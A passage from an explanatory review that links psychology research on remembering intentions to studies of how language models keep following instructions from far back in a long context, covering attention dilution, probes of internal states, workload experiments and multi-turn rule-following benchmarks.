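| Listening for odd digits (experiment 1) | Ordinary | 65% | 60% |
| Saying random digits (experiment 2) | Ordinary | 54% | 34% |
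| Saying random digits (experiment 3) | Ordinary | 53% | 39% |
| Saying random digits (experiment 3) | Bold red capitals | 87% | 95% |

The small drop in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. Saying random digits clearly hurt performance, but not when the target was in bold red capitals. Students who noticed that target could still interrupt their work and press the key, so the load had probably kept the intention from coming to mind rather than blocking the action that followed. Harrison and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the data don't distinguish: busy students may have read the word too superficially to activate the link, or fewer thoughts unrelated to the task may come to mind when people are busy.

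*The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (McGuire and Gutzwiller, 2025) used the odd-digit task in a more realistic setting. Participants, mostly military officers, steered a robot through a series of rooms and sorted identification badges as military or civilian. They also had to press a special key for any badge marked "M.D.". Neither the digit task nor stress reduced their success at this. The result agrees with Harrison's first experiment, but McGuire and Gutzwiller had calculated that they needed 152 participants and had usable data from only 101.

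### Intentions that come back after they are finished

If a cue can trigger an intention without preparation, it can also trigger one the person no longer wants to carry out. Psychologists call it a *commission error* when someone carries out an intention that no longer applies, such as taking a second dose of a medicine.

Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012), in *Whoops, I Did It Again*, asked 73 younger and 72 older adults to press Q whenever they saw *corn* or *dancer*. After a block of trials, they told everyone that this task was over. The two words then appeared five times each among 260 word judgements. Among participants who always saw the two words on a coloured background and did the same ongoing task before and after the intention ended, older adults still pressed Q for 44 percent of the words' appearances and younger adults for 18 percent. When the two words had an ordinary background,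 or when the ongoing task had changed, no group exceeded 8 percent.

While the intention applied, the older adults remembered it about as well as the younger ones, so the difference arose afterwards. One older adult called the error "a conditioned response", and another, who had avoided it, wrote "had to stop myself". Older adults who made the error also did worse on tests of holding back a habitual response. Scullin and colleagues conclude that the word brought the intention back and that some people then failed to suppress it.

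Another possible explanation is that some people kept watching for the words, and 8 of the 26 who made the error made it every time. The age difference remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had reported confusion about the instructions. But they did not use response times to check for continued watching, because the errors would have distorted the comparison.

In *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, Kurtz, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022) give better evidence that the old response returns by itself. They tracked participants' mouse movements and found that people who saw an old cue tended to begin the action they no longer had to perform, then correct their course. This favours a direct link between cue and action over the search that McDaniel and Einstein proposed as an alternative. The tendency was stronger when people had taken on a new intention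 in the meantime, so being prepared for one cue seems to make people more likely to start responding to another that they should now ignore.

### If-then plans

An *implementation intention*, a term introduced by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, is a plan that ties an action to a specific situation, such as "If I see the word *rake*, then I will press Q". The plan should help by strengthening the link between the situation and the action. Harrison and colleagues cite a study in which such plans helped patients with frontal lobe damage, who often struggle to carry out their intentions. In 2012, Rummel, Einstein and Rampey found that if-then plans improved spontaneous retrieval of an intention that participants had been free to set aside.

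The plans do not make remembering automatic. McDaniel and Scullin found in 2010 that generating random numbers impaired remembering even in people who had made a plan. If a plan lets people rely on the cue, it should also slow their other work less, but McDaniel and Scullin could not test this because they had no comparison group without an intention.

A study of how people form intentions gives indirect evidence about whether holding an intention slows them down. Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*, told people to press a key for any fruit and immediately asked what was on their minds. Many were thinking about something else, such as food or an exam. About a third had thought of particular fruits, although the instructions named none. In the final experiment, with 89 participants, people who had focused on particular fruits remembered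 to press the key more often than those who had thought only of the category, and they did not slow down. They may have turned a nonfocal cue into several focal ones, much as an airline assistant's rule could name dogs and cats instead of "an animal". But people chose their own approach, so those who thought of examples may have differed in other ways.

*The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* describes the view that the more strongly people connect a cue with an action, the more likely they are to retrieve the intention after it has been cancelled. If that is right, the people who benefit most from an if-then plan will also find it hardest to drop.

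## How a language model reaches an instruction far back in its context

Psychologists must rely largely on behaviour to infer what brings an intention back to mind, but researchers who run a language model on their own machines can record every number it computes while it processes a message. In principle, they can trace how "my spaniel is coming too" triggers, or fails to trigger, a rule that the airline wrote 59 turns earlier.

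### Queries, keys and values

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that dozens of layers revise in turn. Information passes from one token to another through *attention*. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the attention calculation, then analyses how it fails in long texts.

In each layer, the model uses a token's current vector to compute three others, called the *query*, *key* and *value*, and stores the key and value. When a new token arrives, the model multiplies the new query by every stored key to give each earlier token a score. A closer match between query and key gives a higher score. The model then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This step, called *softmax*, produces weights that add up to one. The model multiplies each value by its weight,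 adds up the results and feeds the sum into the new token's vector.

A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so the animal rule's keys and values are the same at turn 60 as at turn 1, whatever the customer writes. But the attention weights must add up to one, so any weight on other tokens leaves less for the rule.

The customer's message therefore has to produce a query that matches keys the model fixed much earlier. A match is likely if the message contains the word "animal", as the rule does. If it contains "spaniel" instead, the early layers may first have to add the information that a spaniel is an animal, so that a later layer can compute a suitable query.

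### How long conversations dilute a match

A simplified case shows how much the length of the conversation matters. Treat the rule as a single token, and suppose that its score is higher by *g* than the score *s* of each of *N* ordinary tokens. Softmax gives the rule a weight of

*e*^(*s* + *g*) / (*e*^(*s* + *g*) + *N* × *e*^*s*) = *e*^*g* / (*e*^*g* + *N*).

Bansal and colleagues prove that if at least *N* other tokens score within *g* of the one that matters, the formula gives an upper limit on that token's weight.

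| Ordinary tokens (*N*) | Rule's weight if *g* = 8 | Rule's weight if *g* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 54% | 98% |
| 9,000 | 25% | 95% |
| 40,000 | 6.9% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 62% |

Suppose, for illustration, that "I'm travelling with an animal" gives the rule an advantage of 12, and "my spaniel is coming too" gives it an advantage of 8. At turn 60, about 9,000 tokens after the rule, the first message gives the rule nearly all of the weight and the second gives it a quarter. At 2,500 tokens, both messages would have given it more than half. A developer who tested both wordings in a short conversation might therefore see no difference.

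For the rule to keep half of the weight, *g* has to equal the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 7.8 for 2,500 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. Forty times as much text requires an advantage only 3.7 points larger, but a longer conversation doesn't make the customer's message match the rule any better.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured such advantages in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by hiding a passage that contained the answer to a question among other passages. In the parts of the model that do most of the retrieving, the passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 points higher than meaningless filler, but only 2 to 3 points higher than passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. An advantage of 8 over unrelated text is therefore realistic for that model, and 12 is generous. However, the paper averages the scores over whole passages, so individual words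 may stand out more. On the other hand, the model had a direct question to answer, and a passing mention of a spaniel may well produce a weaker match.

Text on the same topic as an instruction takes much more attention away from it than filler does. Suppose the customer has already chatted about a friend's cat, and 100 of the 9,000 tokens score only 2.5 points below the animal rule. Each of those tokens gets as much weight as 245 ordinary ones, and the weight that the spaniel message gives the rule falls from 25 to 8 percent.

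Gao and colleagues found that this competition affected the models' answers. They kept the context at about 128,000 tokens and varied the share of passages that were on topic. In one test, the first tenth of the on-topic passages accounted for 58 percent of the total loss in accuracy. Removing some of the on-topic passages later helped little more than removing the same amount of unrelated text, unless almost no on-topic passages remained.

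### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one attention calculation. Each layer of a model runs many of these calculations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. Gao and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 2 percent of heads retrieve relevant information from the context. A rule can therefore influence the reply through a few heads while most give it almost no weight. Even a weight of 2.9 percent may be enough, since every other token in that example has far less.

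The formula also assumes that the model can get the rule's content only from the rule's own tokens. A token in an earlier reply might already carry some of that content, and later tokens could get it by attending to that token.

Training also affects how a model distributes its attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes how models learn to attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of their content, when nothing else is strongly relevant. In one sample of 4,096 tokens, a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5 percent of its attention to the content of the context. A different fine-tuning method raised this to 41.4 percent.

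Changing how a model calculates attention can reduce its accuracy if the model isn't retrained. Gao and colleagues enlarged the differences between attention scores, which should have favoured the right passage, but accuracy fell. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of tokens, so that a good match has a larger advantage as the text gets longer. It also considers restricting attention to a shortlist of documents, which excludes most of the competing text but gives no weight to a rule outside the shortlist.

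Finally, a model can draw on an instruction that no longer applies. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examines eight models in conversations where users change their requirements, for example when booking something. After a user replaced a requirement, information about the old one remained available in the model at the point where the user had first mentioned it, and could still influence what the model did. Some failures therefore come from applying outdated information, and giving the system prompt more weight would not necessarily prevent them.

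### What it would mean for a model to maintain a rule

For a language model, "maintaining" the animal rule before its trigger arrives could mean several things.

The rule could be active in the model's internal state while the trigger is absent. The vectors the model computes while answering a question about seats would then contain some trace of the rule about animals, even though the rule is irrelevant to the answer.

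The model could also copy the rule forward. Tokens in one reply would pick up its content, tokens in the next reply would pick it up from them, and so on. At turn 60, the model might then be able to apply the rule without reading the original line.

A model that writes out its reasoning could restate the rule, which puts a new copy, with its own keys, in the context for as long as the software keeps the reasoning. But the model has to find the rule before it can restate it, and Bansal and colleagues show that a token of written reasoning can carry no more of a distant passage than the attention weight it gives that passage. Restating can also introduce mistakes. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test with 240 conversations in which users' rules changed. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to write down the current rules before each answer, it got the full set right 0.3 percent of the time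 and followed the rules less often than without this step. Current models are far stronger, and several of the later tests compare models with and without written reasoning.

A model that relies on stored keys doesn't need to maintain the rule in any of these ways. It can leave the rule where it is until a message produces a matching query. *Recurrent* models such as Mamba can't do this, because they compress what they have read into a running state instead of storing a key and a value for every token. A purely recurrent model has to carry a pending rule in its state or lose it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) finds that earlier content can remain readable in that state.

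### Why a pending rule does not slow a model down

The slowing that Smith measured in people has no direct counterpart in a language model. For every token it writes, a standard model runs through the same layers and compares its queries with all the stored keys. Longer text requires more comparisons, but the twenty or so tokens of the animal rule add no more work than any other twenty tokens, even while the rule is pending.

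A pending rule could still make a model write more reasoning or do its other work less well. Mittal's formatting experiment tests for these effects.

Models also differ from people in when they check for a target. In Smith's theory, only a prepared person checks. A model that attends to its whole context compares every new token with the animal rule, so in a sense it is always checking. Its query might still need preparation, though. If the rule has already shaped the model's internal state, the word "spaniel" may be more likely to produce a query that matches the rule. Otherwise, the word has to produce that query by itself.

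### Attention to the system prompt during a conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report some of the first measurements in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They made two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and found that the chatbots followed their prompts less and less over eight rounds. In 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they also tracked how much of one attention head's weight went to the system prompt.

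The weight stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Simple dilution would instead lower it steadily with each new token, no matter who wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own words keep its vectors within a narrow range of directions, while the other speaker's words widen that range. If they are right, sixty turns of conversation would weaken the effect of the airline's prompt more than a single reply of the same total length.

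This is limited evidence about current systems. The published plot covers one attention head of a model that could read only 4,096 tokens, and Li and colleagues say only that attention and compliance declined together. A causal link is more plausible because their method for increasing attention to the system prompt gave a better balance of compliance and general performance than two alternatives.

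*SysBench* (2024) reports a strong correlation between following the system prompt and the share of attention the prompt receives, averaged over all heads and layers. This average is hard to interpret because most heads do little retrieval, and because the system prompt usually comes first in the text and models tend to attend to the first tokens regardless of their content.

The instruction's wording also matters. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, point out that an instruction to begin every response with a certain letter shares almost no words with the questions it applies to. It is relevant because it is an instruction, and a model presumably has to learn to look up always-on rules for that reason, whatever the user is talking about. That habit could also help it find conditional rules, but it would still have to work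 out whether their conditions were met.

### Traces of instructions inside the model

Attention weights show where a model gets information from. To find out what it has picked up, researchers examine the vectors themselves.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave four small models the same requests with and without a formatting instruction, such as answering in lowercase. They recorded the vector at the last token before the reply and averaged the difference between the two versions. When they added this average difference to the models' vectors during replies to requests without the instruction, the models followed the missing instruction about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent by chance. So by the time the models begin to answer, an always-on rule has left a trace that can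 affect the reply. Unlike the animal rule, though, an always-on rule already applies at that point.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's vectors, to predict whether a reply would comply with its instructions. The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88 at the start of the reply, where 0.5 is chance, but only between 0.54 and 0.58 halfway through. The information may have faded, or it may have taken a form that the probe couldn't detect. The probe also failed on types of instruction absent from its training data, so it had not learned a general signal of compliance.

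*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can keep something active while writing text that doesn't need it. Lindsey told several versions of Claude to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. He measured how closely the vectors for each word of the sentence resembled the model's representation of aquariums. In every model, the resemblance was above the baseline, and on average it was stronger than when he told the model *not* to think about aquariums. It varied from word to word with no obvious pattern. In Claude Opus 4.1, the resemblance had disappeared by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote.

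Lindsey's models were told to think about aquariums at that moment, and they had to do so for only one sentence. The airline's rule doesn't tell the model to think about animals while it sorts out seats. Lindsey's result shows that models can hold an unrelated idea in this way, but it doesn't show that they do so with a rule that doesn't apply yet.

Other findings of persistence involve content the model is already using. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that the broad category of a patient's illness stays readable through 2,000 tokens of generated text, but that text is about the patient. Models also choose some words in advance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes earlier work in which Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line of verse that led to it. This looks more like an intention, though it lasts for only a few words.

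In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to read a model's vectors near the end of a reply and list the instructions the model had received. Across four kinds of prompt, the system recovered 77 percent of the instructions. When the researchers reprocessed the same replies and blocked every reply token from attending to the prompt, the system still recovered 54 percent.

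The 54 percent must come from information in the reply itself, because the whole reply was cut off from the prompt and the model had no instructions to copy forward. GPT-5.5, which saw only the text of the reply, recovered 59 percent. The drop from 77 to 54 percent shows that access to the prompt adds information to the model's internal state, but not whether each token gets it directly from the prompt or from earlier tokens in the reply. The main test prompts were also short, at around 1,000 tokens.

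### A conditional rule at the moment it applies

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how a model carries out a simple conditional rule, which tells it to answer "dog" for any number above 5 and "cat" for all others. Each prompt gave the rule, eight worked examples and a new number. They copied the model's vector at one layer from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed. Some copied vectors came from prompts with a different number, and others from prompts that swapped the two answers.

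In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the vectors at the number's position encoded whether it was greater than 5 by around layers 14 and 15. By layers 21 and 22, that result had reached the last token of the prompt. At that stage, copying in a vector from a prompt whose number fell on the other side of 5 changed the answer, but copying one from a prompt that only swapped the answers did not. From layer 23 onwards, the vectors carried the answer word. The same early test of the condition appeared in three models and six languages.

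This separates recognising that a rule applies from producing the right response. If the same were true of an airline assistant, an engineer might be able to tell a trigger failure from an action failure by checking whether the model had represented the spaniel as a travelling animal. But the task studied was very simple. The rule was recent, eight examples had just demonstrated it, and the model had no other task. In the terms used for people, the number was a focal cue and the model was about as well prepared as it could be.

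Thavarasa and Sukumar took no measurements before the number appeared. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have looked inside a model for a conditional rule before its trigger appeared. It is therefore unknown whether models maintain such rules, either by keeping them active or by copying them forward.

The experiment is feasible with open models. A researcher could train a probe to tell whether a conversation about seats and baggage began with the animal rule or some other rule, and test it at turn 30. She would need to check that the rule couldn't be identified from the replies alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, includes a similar check. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone could account for a score of about 0.80.

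Blocking attention would be a more direct test. If the researcher blocked attention to the rule from turns 2 to 59 but allowed it from turn 60, the model could not have kept the rule active in the meantime. If it still told the customer to register her spaniel, the message at turn 60 alone would have been enough to bring the rule back. If the researcher blocked attention to the rule only from turn 60 and the model still gave the 48-hour notice, it must have copied the rule forward. The first test would rule out continued preparation, which psychologists can never do with certainty in people.

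## Formatting rules under a heavier workload: Mittal's 2026 experiment

Testing a model's behaviour is easier than looking inside it, because a researcher can give the model more work and check whether it still follows a rule. Avni Mittal did this in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, putting the rule and the extra work in the same prompt. The rule stays in the context throughout, so a storage failure can't explain a lapse. Most of the rules are always-on, so the experiment tests the effect of workload within one reply rather than the effect of a long wait.

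Mittal took the rules from IFEval, a public set of prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, and used 15 of its 25 kinds of rule, with six prompts for each. A typical prompt is a request for an essay in all capital letters. Other rules require a title, a fixed closing phrase, an exact number of bullet points or no commas. Mittal followed each prompt with the words "Additionally, please also complete the following" and then a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic word problems, or a news article to summarise.

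The experiment tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment used over 8,000 prompts across all its conditions. The table shows how often the models followed the rule.

| Extra work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
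| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Every kind of extra work reduced compliance, by 1 to 20 points. But more work did not always reduce it further, since DeepSeek and Llama did better with three arithmetic problems than with one. Differences between the samples may partly explain this. The percentages for five problems all fit a total of 54 replies per model, too few to cover all 90 prompts, so the mix of rules may have changed along with the workload.

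Other evidence links workload to missed instructions. In one version of *TriggerBench*, an explicit request accompanies the trigger, and nearly all the models Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse in that version. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that models are less likely to follow instructions about their written reasoning when the problems are harder.

### Rules about endings and rules about avoidance

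Compliance fell much more for some kinds of rule than for others. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, when Mittal added one arithmetic problem.

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Write the whole reply in JSON, a data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
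| Use only capital letters | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Stay within a word limit | 0 | 0 | −6 |

With six prompts per rule and three runs, each figure comes from comparing only about 18 replies with 18 others. A drop of 50 percentage points means nine more failures.

Mittal attributes the pattern to when each rule applies. A model can apply a ban on commas at every token, but it has to save a closing phrase until it has written hundreds of tokens about something else. In the terms used for people's intentions, the ban would be a maintained intention and the closing phrase a deferred one.

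The rule about capital letters is a problem for this explanation. It applies at every word, just like the ban on commas, yet all three models broke it more often under load. Applying everywhere also doesn't make a rule safer. Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity* that a single comma breaks the ban. A model that slipped once in every thousand tokens would keep commas out of only 55 percent of its 600-token replies.

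Models can also reliably follow rules about the end of a reply. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) finds that they consistently follow one of the rules, which asks for a postscript. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), models also had to answer as a given persona. Rules about forbidden words and fixed closing phrases were among those where compliance fell most.

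Avoidance rules may be easier to follow. Kutomanov cites earlier tests in which GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, always obeyed a ban on commas but hit an exact number of characters only 62 percent of the time. Extra work can have little visible effect on compliance with an easy rule. If it cut the odds of following any rule to a quarter of their usual value, compliance would fall from 99 to 96 percent for an easy rule, but from 80 to 50 percent for a harder one. Asking for the same phrase at the start of some replies and the end of others would separate the effects of timing and difficulty better than comparing a ban on commas with a required closing phrase.

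Models also seem to obey avoidance rules partly by planning a different answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, banned commas, the word "the" and other common items in seven models. The models usually obeyed, but their answers were 14 to 48 percent less comprehensive than unrestricted ones, a loss that scoring only compliance would miss. In three of the models, a probe could predict much of the variation in answer length before the model had written a word. The same models could write fuller answers within the rules if they first answered freely and then rewrote the result. A model may still check each token, but that can't fully explain how it obeys such a ban.

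### What the failed replies looked like

Mittal read all 187 replies in which a model did the extra task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without the extra task. In most of the groups Mittal describes, the model followed the rule in one part of the reply but not in another.

One prompt contained a request for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, followed by a news article to summarise. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. The program counted this as a failure because the reply did not end with the phrase. But the instruction applied to the *song*, so the model had arguably done what it was told. Mittal classified 44 of the 187 failures as this type, with the required ending in the middle of the reply.

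In one of the clearer failures, DeepSeek had to rewrite a sentence without using commas "in your response". It avoided them in the sentence, then used two while solving the arithmetic problem. It had evidently applied the rule once, so it doesn't seem to have overlooked the rule entirely. It may have lost track of the rule when the task changed, or applied it only to the first task. An airline assistant could make the same mistake if it applied the rule about animals to a customer's first booking but not to her second.

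### The closing reminder

In another condition, Mittal put the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent with every kind of extra work.

Some deployed software repeats rules in a similar way. This simple change may not account for all of the large improvement, though, because the new prompts also left out the original writing task. A model that would have written an essay and solved an arithmetic problem now only had to solve the problem, and its average reply shrank from 624 tokens to 317. With one task, there was also no doubt about which part of the reply the rule covered. These differences may explain why compliance was higher than it had been without any extra work. Mittal acknowledges changing several parts of the prompt at once without testing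 them separately.

A later part of the experiment isolates the reminder's effect better, because the prompts differ only in whether they end with the reminder. In that part, the reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. It seemed to raise compliance by more than 20 points in some conditions and lower it by as much in others, but each condition had only ten prompts per model. A closing reminder probably helps a little, but the experiment doesn't show that it can restore almost perfect compliance by itself.

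### Several rules at once

That later part tested how compliance changes as the number of rules grows. Mittal combined one, two, three or five rules with zero, one or three arithmetic problems, and counted a reply as compliant only if it followed every rule.

With no arithmetic to do, o4-mini followed a single rule in every reply but followed all five rules in only 55 percent of replies. With three problems to solve, it followed a single rule in 97 percent of replies and all five in 33 percent. Llama followed all five rules in 95 percent of replies without arithmetic and 75 percent with three problems. DeepSeek followed all five in 65 percent of replies in both cases.

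Adding rules would lower joint compliance even if the rules did not affect one another, since each rule is another chance to fail. Averaged over the three workloads, o4-mini followed a single rule 99 percent of the time. At that rate, it would follow five independent rules together 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵). It actually followed all five about 48 percent of the time, equivalent to 86 percent per rule. So o4-mini followed each rule less reliably when it had others to follow.

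This could mean that the model can follow only a limited number of rules at once, but the rules can also make one another harder to follow. A word limit makes it harder to write a given number of bullet points, and all three models did worse on that pair than on the average pair. Kutomanov therefore designed rules that don't interfere with one another. Each replaces one word with another, such as *lake* with *stone*, in a meaningless string of words. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could apply about 37 such rules at once and still make 95 percent of the replacements correctly. This suggests that five formatting rules are hard to follow largely because they must fit into one text, not because of their number.

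### Do rules make the main task harder?

Mittal also reports an effect in the other direction, with o4-mini's accuracy in arithmetic falling from 93 to 27 percent when it had to follow a formatting rule. This resembles the slowing that Smith found in people, but the 93 percent is for one problem without a rule, and the 27 percent is for three problems with a rule. Mittal gives no figure for three problems without a rule. With five problems and a rule, accuracy was 54 percent, so the extra problems can't explain the low score on three.

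The scoring may be at fault, because the program took the last number in a reply as the answer, and a required postscript or closing phrase could easily add another number after it. A limit of 2,048 tokens might also have cut some replies short, although that should have had the largest effect when there were five problems.

The losses are smaller when the same type of task is compared with and without a rule. With a rule, accuracy was 3 to 11 points lower on a single arithmetic problem, 6 to 10 points lower on a multiple-choice question, and hardly different on trivia. Scoring errors could also explain some of the loss. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that their program missed correct mathematical answers inside formatted text, which exaggerated the loss from formatting.

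Even with better scoring, Lee and colleagues found that asking for formats such as JSON reduced accuracy in most of the open models they tested, while three recent closed models lost little or nothing. One of those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost far more on hard mathematics in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). It solved 81 percent of the problems when told in detail how to set out its working in prose, but only 53 percent when it had to put the same elements into JSON. Much of the loss occurred because replies reached the token limit. However, GPT-4o mini still scored 28 points lower with JSON than with ordinary step-by-step answers when it was given four times as many tokens.

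Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) made the fairest comparison so far in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. For each problem that a model had already solved, they turned features of its answer, such as length or method, into five rules. The model then tried the problem again with these rules, which its first answer already met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 97 percent of the mathematics problems but only 85 percent of the questions that required combining several facts.

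Some of that loss would occur without any rules, because a model may fail a problem on a second attempt or when the wording changes. Qi and colleagues checked this with six models by padding the mathematics problems to the same length without adding rules. The models still scored 3 to 8 points lower on the versions with rules. In failed replies, the models also paid more attention to the rules, especially towards the end. Too much attention to the rules may have disrupted the work, or models that were already struggling may have turned back to the prompt.

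### Testing the cost of a pending rule

All of these rules were in force while the model worked, so *carrying them out* could explain its worse performance. The preparatory account predicts that *holding* an intention before its cue appears worsens performance. Smith therefore timed people only on strings that were not targets.

Studies of coding agents, which are models that write and run software, offer slightly closer evidence. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same tasks with and without a file of standing instructions. The files did not reliably change how many tasks the agents completed, but they raised the cost of running the agents by over 20 percent. The agents followed the instructions, for example by running more tests, so the increase again includes the cost of carrying them out. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*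 (2026) also finds no clear effect on correctness, but its 288 runs could have missed a difference of up to 10 points for one agent and 15 for the other.

A matched test would give a model the same arithmetic problems with and without a conditional rule that none of the problems triggers. The rule might be "If an answer is above 500, add the word *large*". This trigger is focal because the model has to work out the answer anyway. A nonfocal trigger would be "If the problem contains a word beginning with *q*". The preparatory account predicts that either rule would make the model do worse on the arithmetic, while the multiprocess framework predicts this mainly for the nonfocal one.

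The version without a pending rule needs to be as long as the version with one. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distracting text can shorten a model's reasoning by 18 percent. A good control would keep the same rule and add a note that it has expired, much as Scullin and colleagues compared suspended intentions with finished ones.

The problems should be hard enough for a loss of accuracy to show, with a generous token limit and scoring that formatting can't confuse. The researcher should record the length of the reasoning as well as accuracy, since a model might compensate by reasoning for longer. If one problem in ten had a different outcome in the two versions, she would need about 2,000 problems to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point loss. She would also have to include some triggers in separate problems, because the rule would also have no effect on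 a model that ignored it. Even then, as with people, lower accuracy or longer reasoning would not show that the model needed the preparation.

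## Rules tested over many turns of conversation

Mittal tested rules within a single reply. Several groups have since tested rules over longer conversations. Most used rules that apply throughout the conversation, which let them score every reply.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran fifty-turn conversations in *SEQUOR*. They took their rules from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, where users had written instructions such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". They kept 1,446 rules after discarding those that suit only certain requests, those that models follow by default and those that automated judges disagree about. A language model wrote fifty everyday questions for each of 200 invented people, and another model judged whether each reply followed every rule in force. In a separate check, this judge wrongly failed almost 12 percent of compliant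 replies. These errors lower all the scores but should not produce a decline over time.

The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the fiftieth, both for the average of eleven models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Rules in force | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from turn 1 | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules from turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
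| One rule at turn 1, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63 percent figure exaggerates the effect of length, because it compares replies under one rule with replies under three. But with all three rules in force, models still did worse if the rules had arrived one at a time than if they had all arrived at turn 1. This is surprising, since two of the three rules had been given more recently when they arrived one at a time.

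In another version, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, then often fell faster than it had under the first rule. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they follow it less accurately as more turns pass.

Part of the decline may be storage failure. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the software dropped the oldest text, which would eventually include a rule from turn 1. Dropped text can't explain the result for rules added or replaced at random, because every rule in force in that test had appeared within the last fifteen turns.

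### How earlier replies influence later ones

Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or combining them with new ones. Models may also be imitating their own earlier replies. When a user adds a rule at turn 11, the context already holds ten replies written without it, whereas most of those replies would follow a rule that had applied since turn 1.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model obeys an always-on rule with probability *a* if its previous reply obeyed the rule, and with probability *b* if its previous reply broke it. In a long conversation, the share of obedient replies, *p*, settles where *p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, which gives

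*p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10, a model that obeys the rule 95 percent of the time at turn 1 obeys it 76 percent of the time at turn 8 and eventually 67 percent of the time. The rate falls because the model copies its occasional mistakes, not because the instruction weakens. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.30, a model that obeys only 70 percent of the time at turn 1 eventually obeys 97 percent of the time, because it copies its successes.

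An always-on rule can therefore seem to fade when the model still has full access to it, or seem to hold when the instruction itself has little effect. Earlier replies neither follow nor break the airline's animal rule. By turn 60, the model has given 59 replies that don't mention animals, so imitating them would favour leaving animals out again.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used earlier replies written in advance by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so that the model under test wrote only the last reply and could not copy its own mistakes. Across 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance with format rules did not decline between four and ten turns. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the latest one.

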